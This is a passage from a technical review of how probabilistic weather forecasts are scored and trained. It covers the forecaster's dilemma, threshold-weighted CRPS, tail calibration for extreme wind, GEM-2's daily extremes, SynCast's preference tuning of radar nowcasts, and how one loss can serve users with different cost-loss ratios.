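The extreme version of this weighting counts only the days when severe weather occurred. People often judge forecasters this way after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court tried six scientists and an official over the failure to warn the public and convicted them of manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

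Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that judging forecasts only after disasters favours exaggeration. On days when a storm hits a town, a forecaster who always announces a 100% chance looks perfect, and one who correctly announces 50% looks hesitant. The exaggeration does the forecaster no harm, because nobody evaluates the forecast when the predicted disaster doesn't happen (*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, 2023).

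Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of zero and a variance of 1, where one third of the variance was predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. The second forecaster always gave the long-term distribution, and the third, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% |
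|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-term distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. This result depends on how predictable the outcome is. When the predictable part was large enough, the perfect forecaster was also the best on the extreme cases.

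The problem applies to any weight that depends on the outcome. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ and outcomes follow the density $g(y)$, the forecast with the best expected score is

$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

Giving storms a weight of 3 therefore turns a true 50% chance into a 75% forecast. The average strength under that forecast is 7.5, as in the table of weights. A diffusion model trained this way would probably produce storms too often, which may be why heavier weighting made HRRRCast's distribution of reflectivity less realistic.

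Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this bias. An evaluator can take all the days when a forecaster gave a high chance of a storm and count how often one occurred.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasises extremes without rewarding exaggeration:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\right)^2dz$$

The weight now depends on the threshold $z$, not on the observed outcome. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of people who act only when the temperature exceeds 40°C. For them, $w(z)$ can be 1 above 40°C and 0 below. A forecast of 43°C on a mild day is still penalised.

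If only strengths above 8 matter in the storm example, a forecast probability $q$ has an expected score of

$$2\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]$$

This is lowest when $q=p$. In the simulation, the threshold-weighted CRPS restored the correct order, with scores of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the long-term distribution and 0.575 for the extremist.

The small gap between the first two shows a limitation of weighted scores. Most cases involve no extreme, so they contribute little to the score. Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably different scores identified the better of two forecasts, and found that weighted scores generally did no better than unweighted ones.

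A related score, the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, helps compare deterministic neural and physics-based models. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), it removes biases that may come from the training loss and measures how informative the forecasts are about extremes. A good score therefore shows what a user could achieve after recalibrating the forecast, but the original forecast may still make extremes too weak.

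### Calibrating forecasts of extreme wind

The threshold-weighted CRPS can also be part of a training loss. On its own, with a weight of zero below the threshold, it would leave forecasts of ordinary weather unconstrained, so developers add it to the standard CRPS. The extra term would not change the best forecast for a model that could represent the true probabilities and had unlimited data. Real models reduce some errors at the expense of others, and the extra term puts more weight on errors above the threshold.

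In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tested this on wind forecasts made three days ahead for 124 UK weather stations. They used three statistical models that correct the Met Office's physics-based ensemble, and defined extreme wind as speeds above 12.5 metres per second, which occur about 2.5% of the time.

Their goal was tail calibration, which means that the forecast chance of exceeding the threshold matches how often the wind exceeds it, and that the forecast gives the right distribution of speeds when it does. None of the three models was tail calibrated when trained on the CRPS alone. The researchers then added either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty for poor tail calibration. The table shows the percentage improvement in each measure, and negative numbers mean the measure got worse.

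| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear statistical model | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45 | −14 | −0.1 |
| Linear statistical model | Tail penalty | 65 | −187 | −4.8 |
| Neural network, fixed distribution shape | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Neural network, fixed distribution shape | Tail penalty | 2 | −16 | −0.1 |
| Generative neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49 | 1 | −0.2 |
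| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | 57 | −42 | −1.0 |

The 187% figure overstates the deterioration because the linear model's overall calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. The threshold-weighted CRPS was still the better compromise, with similar gains in all three models and almost no loss of overall accuracy. The forecasts' threshold-weighted CRPS improved by less than 0.5%, so the main benefit was more reliable probabilities, with little gain in overall accuracy for extremes.

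The researchers also trained each neural network 100 times from different random starting points. The CRPS hardly varied between runs, but tail calibration varied greatly. Two models with nearly the same CRPS can therefore give very different warnings of extreme wind. The extra terms reduced the variation in tail calibration, but this effect has not yet been tested in a global model or for much rarer winds.

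### Forecasting the quantities people use

Many decisions depend on quantities that a weather model does not predict directly. Suppose the temperature at a farm is 2°C at midnight, falls to −1°C at 4 a.m. and is back to 1°C by 6 a.m. A model that forecasts every six hours could be correct at each step and still show no frost. The lowest of these correct values can never be below the day's true minimum, so using it as the minimum underestimates the cold.

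*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GEM-2, a global ensemble model from the forecasting company Salient. GEM-2 forecasts in 24-hour steps, predicting each day's maximum and minimum temperature alongside the state of the atmosphere. It does not feed the maximum and minimum into the next step. The training loss is the fair CRPS for both groups of variables.

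Rauba and colleagues compared GEM-2 with the physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA over two years. GEM-2 had a better CRPS for daily maximum and minimum temperature, precipitation, wind speed and the height of the 500-hectopascal level, at lead times of up to 40 days. They also compared its relative economic value with that of Google DeepMind's FGN. GEM-2's was higher for short-range temperature and for high daily maxima at most lead times, while FGN's was higher at 7 and 14 days, especially for wind, precipitation and the 500-hectopascal level.

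The temperature comparison somewhat favours GEM-2 because FGN does not predict daily extremes, so the researchers estimated them from its average temperatures and the usual difference between day and night. The comparison shows the practical advantage of predicting the required quantity directly, but it may underestimate how well FGN could do if it were also trained on daily extremes.

The theory behind GEM-2 describes a user who chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

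$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,Y)\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the quantity that matters to the user, and the utility $U$ measures how good the result of an action is. GEM-2 is built around the quantities users need, but its training loss contains no utilities. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge this and leave training on explicit costs and losses for future work.

### Tuning a model by ranked forecasts

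When a goal is hard to write as a formula, developers can train a model on comparisons between outputs. Language-model developers do this by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *SynCast* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a diffusion model that predicts radar images of rain up to three hours ahead, but ranks the forecasts using two scores instead of human preferences.

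The first score was the false alarm ratio, the share of forecast events that did not occur. The second was the critical success index (CSI), which also counts missed events. For each case, the model generated several forecasts from different random noise, and the researchers added the average of these forecasts as another candidate. At each lead time, they picked the best and worst image on each score. They joined the best images into a preferred sequence and the worst into a rejected one.

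Let $e_w$ and $e_l$ be the network's squared errors when it removes noise from the preferred and rejected sequences, and let $e_w^0$ and $e_l^0$ be the same errors for the network before tuning. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(-\kappa\left[(e_w-e_w^0)-(e_l-e_l^0)\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The loss falls as the network becomes better at reconstructing preferred sequences relative to rejected ones, so it generates forecasts like them more often. The scores only rank the images, so they do not have to change smoothly with the forecast.

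Tuning on CSI alone made the model predict rain over larger areas, which increased false alarms. Xu and colleagues therefore tuned first on the false alarm ratio and then on CSI, with an extra term to preserve the first improvement. They applied the method to their own model and to two existing ones, PreDiff and DiffCast. The table shows the results before and after tuning on radar data from the United States. The last column shows CSI calculated after averaging the rain over blocks of 16 by 16 cells.

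| Model | False alarm ratio | CSI, original grid | CSI, 16 × 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynCast | 0.526 → 0.505 | 0.242 → 0.251 | 0.294 → 0.305 |
| PreDiff | 0.590 → 0.577 | 0.248 → 0.258 | 0.306 → 0.294 |
| DiffCast | 0.601 → 0.570 | 0.235 → 0.229 | 0.299 → 0.280 |

False alarms decreased in all three models, but DiffCast's CSI fell, and so did PreDiff's at the coarser scale. On data from France and Hong Kong, both scores improved for every model.

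Reducing false alarms can make a forecast less useful. The town in the storm example should protect itself when the chance of a storm reaches 10%, even when nine out of ten warnings at that level prove false. A model tuned to avoid false alarms might leave out the uncertain storms that the town needs to know about.

The ranking could also make forecasts less realistic. A preferred sequence may combine images from different forecasts, so its storms could jump between positions. The average forecast is also a candidate, and whenever it ranks first, training favours a smoother image. Xu and colleagues' scores compare each forecast time separately, so they do not measure whether the rain moves realistically.

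Forecasters could supply the rankings instead. Tuning used at most 1,200 examples (100 to 300 updates with four examples each). The Met Office meteorologists who evaluated DGMR assessed a total of 1,120 cases, so collecting enough human rankings appears feasible. The rankings would still reflect the priorities of the forecasters who took part.

### One loss for many users

A training loss fitted to one user's decision can harm other users. If a network trained on the town's expenses announced a 100% chance of a storm whenever the true chance was above 10%, the town would be no worse off, but the factory would halt production at a cost of 6 on days when its expected loss from continuing was only 5.

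Costs also change, and users often know them only roughly. If the town's cost of protection doubled to 2, it should act at a 20% chance of a storm instead of 10%. The town can change that trigger itself if it has a probability forecast, but if it has a map trained on weighted squared error, the developers would have to reduce the weight on storms from 36 to 16 and retrain the model.

General probability scores already take account of a wide range of decisions. Consider users who all face a loss of 1 but have different costs $c$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A user pays $c$ if the forecast probability $p$ is above $c$, and $y$ otherwise, so the average expense is $p^2/2+y(1-p)$. With perfect forecasts it would be $y/2$. The average extra expense due to the forecast is therefore

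$$\frac{p^2}{2}+y(1-p)-\frac{y}{2}=\frac{(p-y)^2}{2}$$

For a given threshold, users' extra expense, averaged over all ratios of cost to loss, is half the squared error of the forecast probability. The CRPS adds up that squared error over every threshold, so minimising the CRPS also minimises the average extra expense across all thresholds and ratios.

Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread so evenly. Someone protecting a dam or a hospital may need to act on a 0.1% chance, which a 50-member ensemble cannot represent. Rauba and colleagues found that the models they tested provided little or no value for precipitation and wind when the cost of protection was less than 1% of the potential loss. A threshold-weighted CRPS can emphasise users who care about extreme weather, but it still weights all their cost-loss ratios equally.

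Different users may also prefer different forecasting systems. Carpenter and colleagues compared the HRRRCast ensemble with HREF, an operational ensemble of physics-based models, for three-hour rainfall between July and October 2026. HREF's probabilities were more reliable for light and moderate rain, while HRRRCast's were more reliable for totals above 25 mm. Someone planning for floods would not see this difference in a single average score. Rasp and colleagues note that ECMWF tracks many scores and collects feedback from its own experts and outside users, who are interested in different aspects of the forecasts.

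A shared model therefore has good reason to aim for reliable probabilities across the whole range of weather. A user whose costs are stable and well understood can add a specialised correction afterwards, as Wessel and colleagues did for extreme wind, without changing the forecast for everyone else. Some decisions also depend on the joint distribution, for instance when one emergency crew covers both cells.
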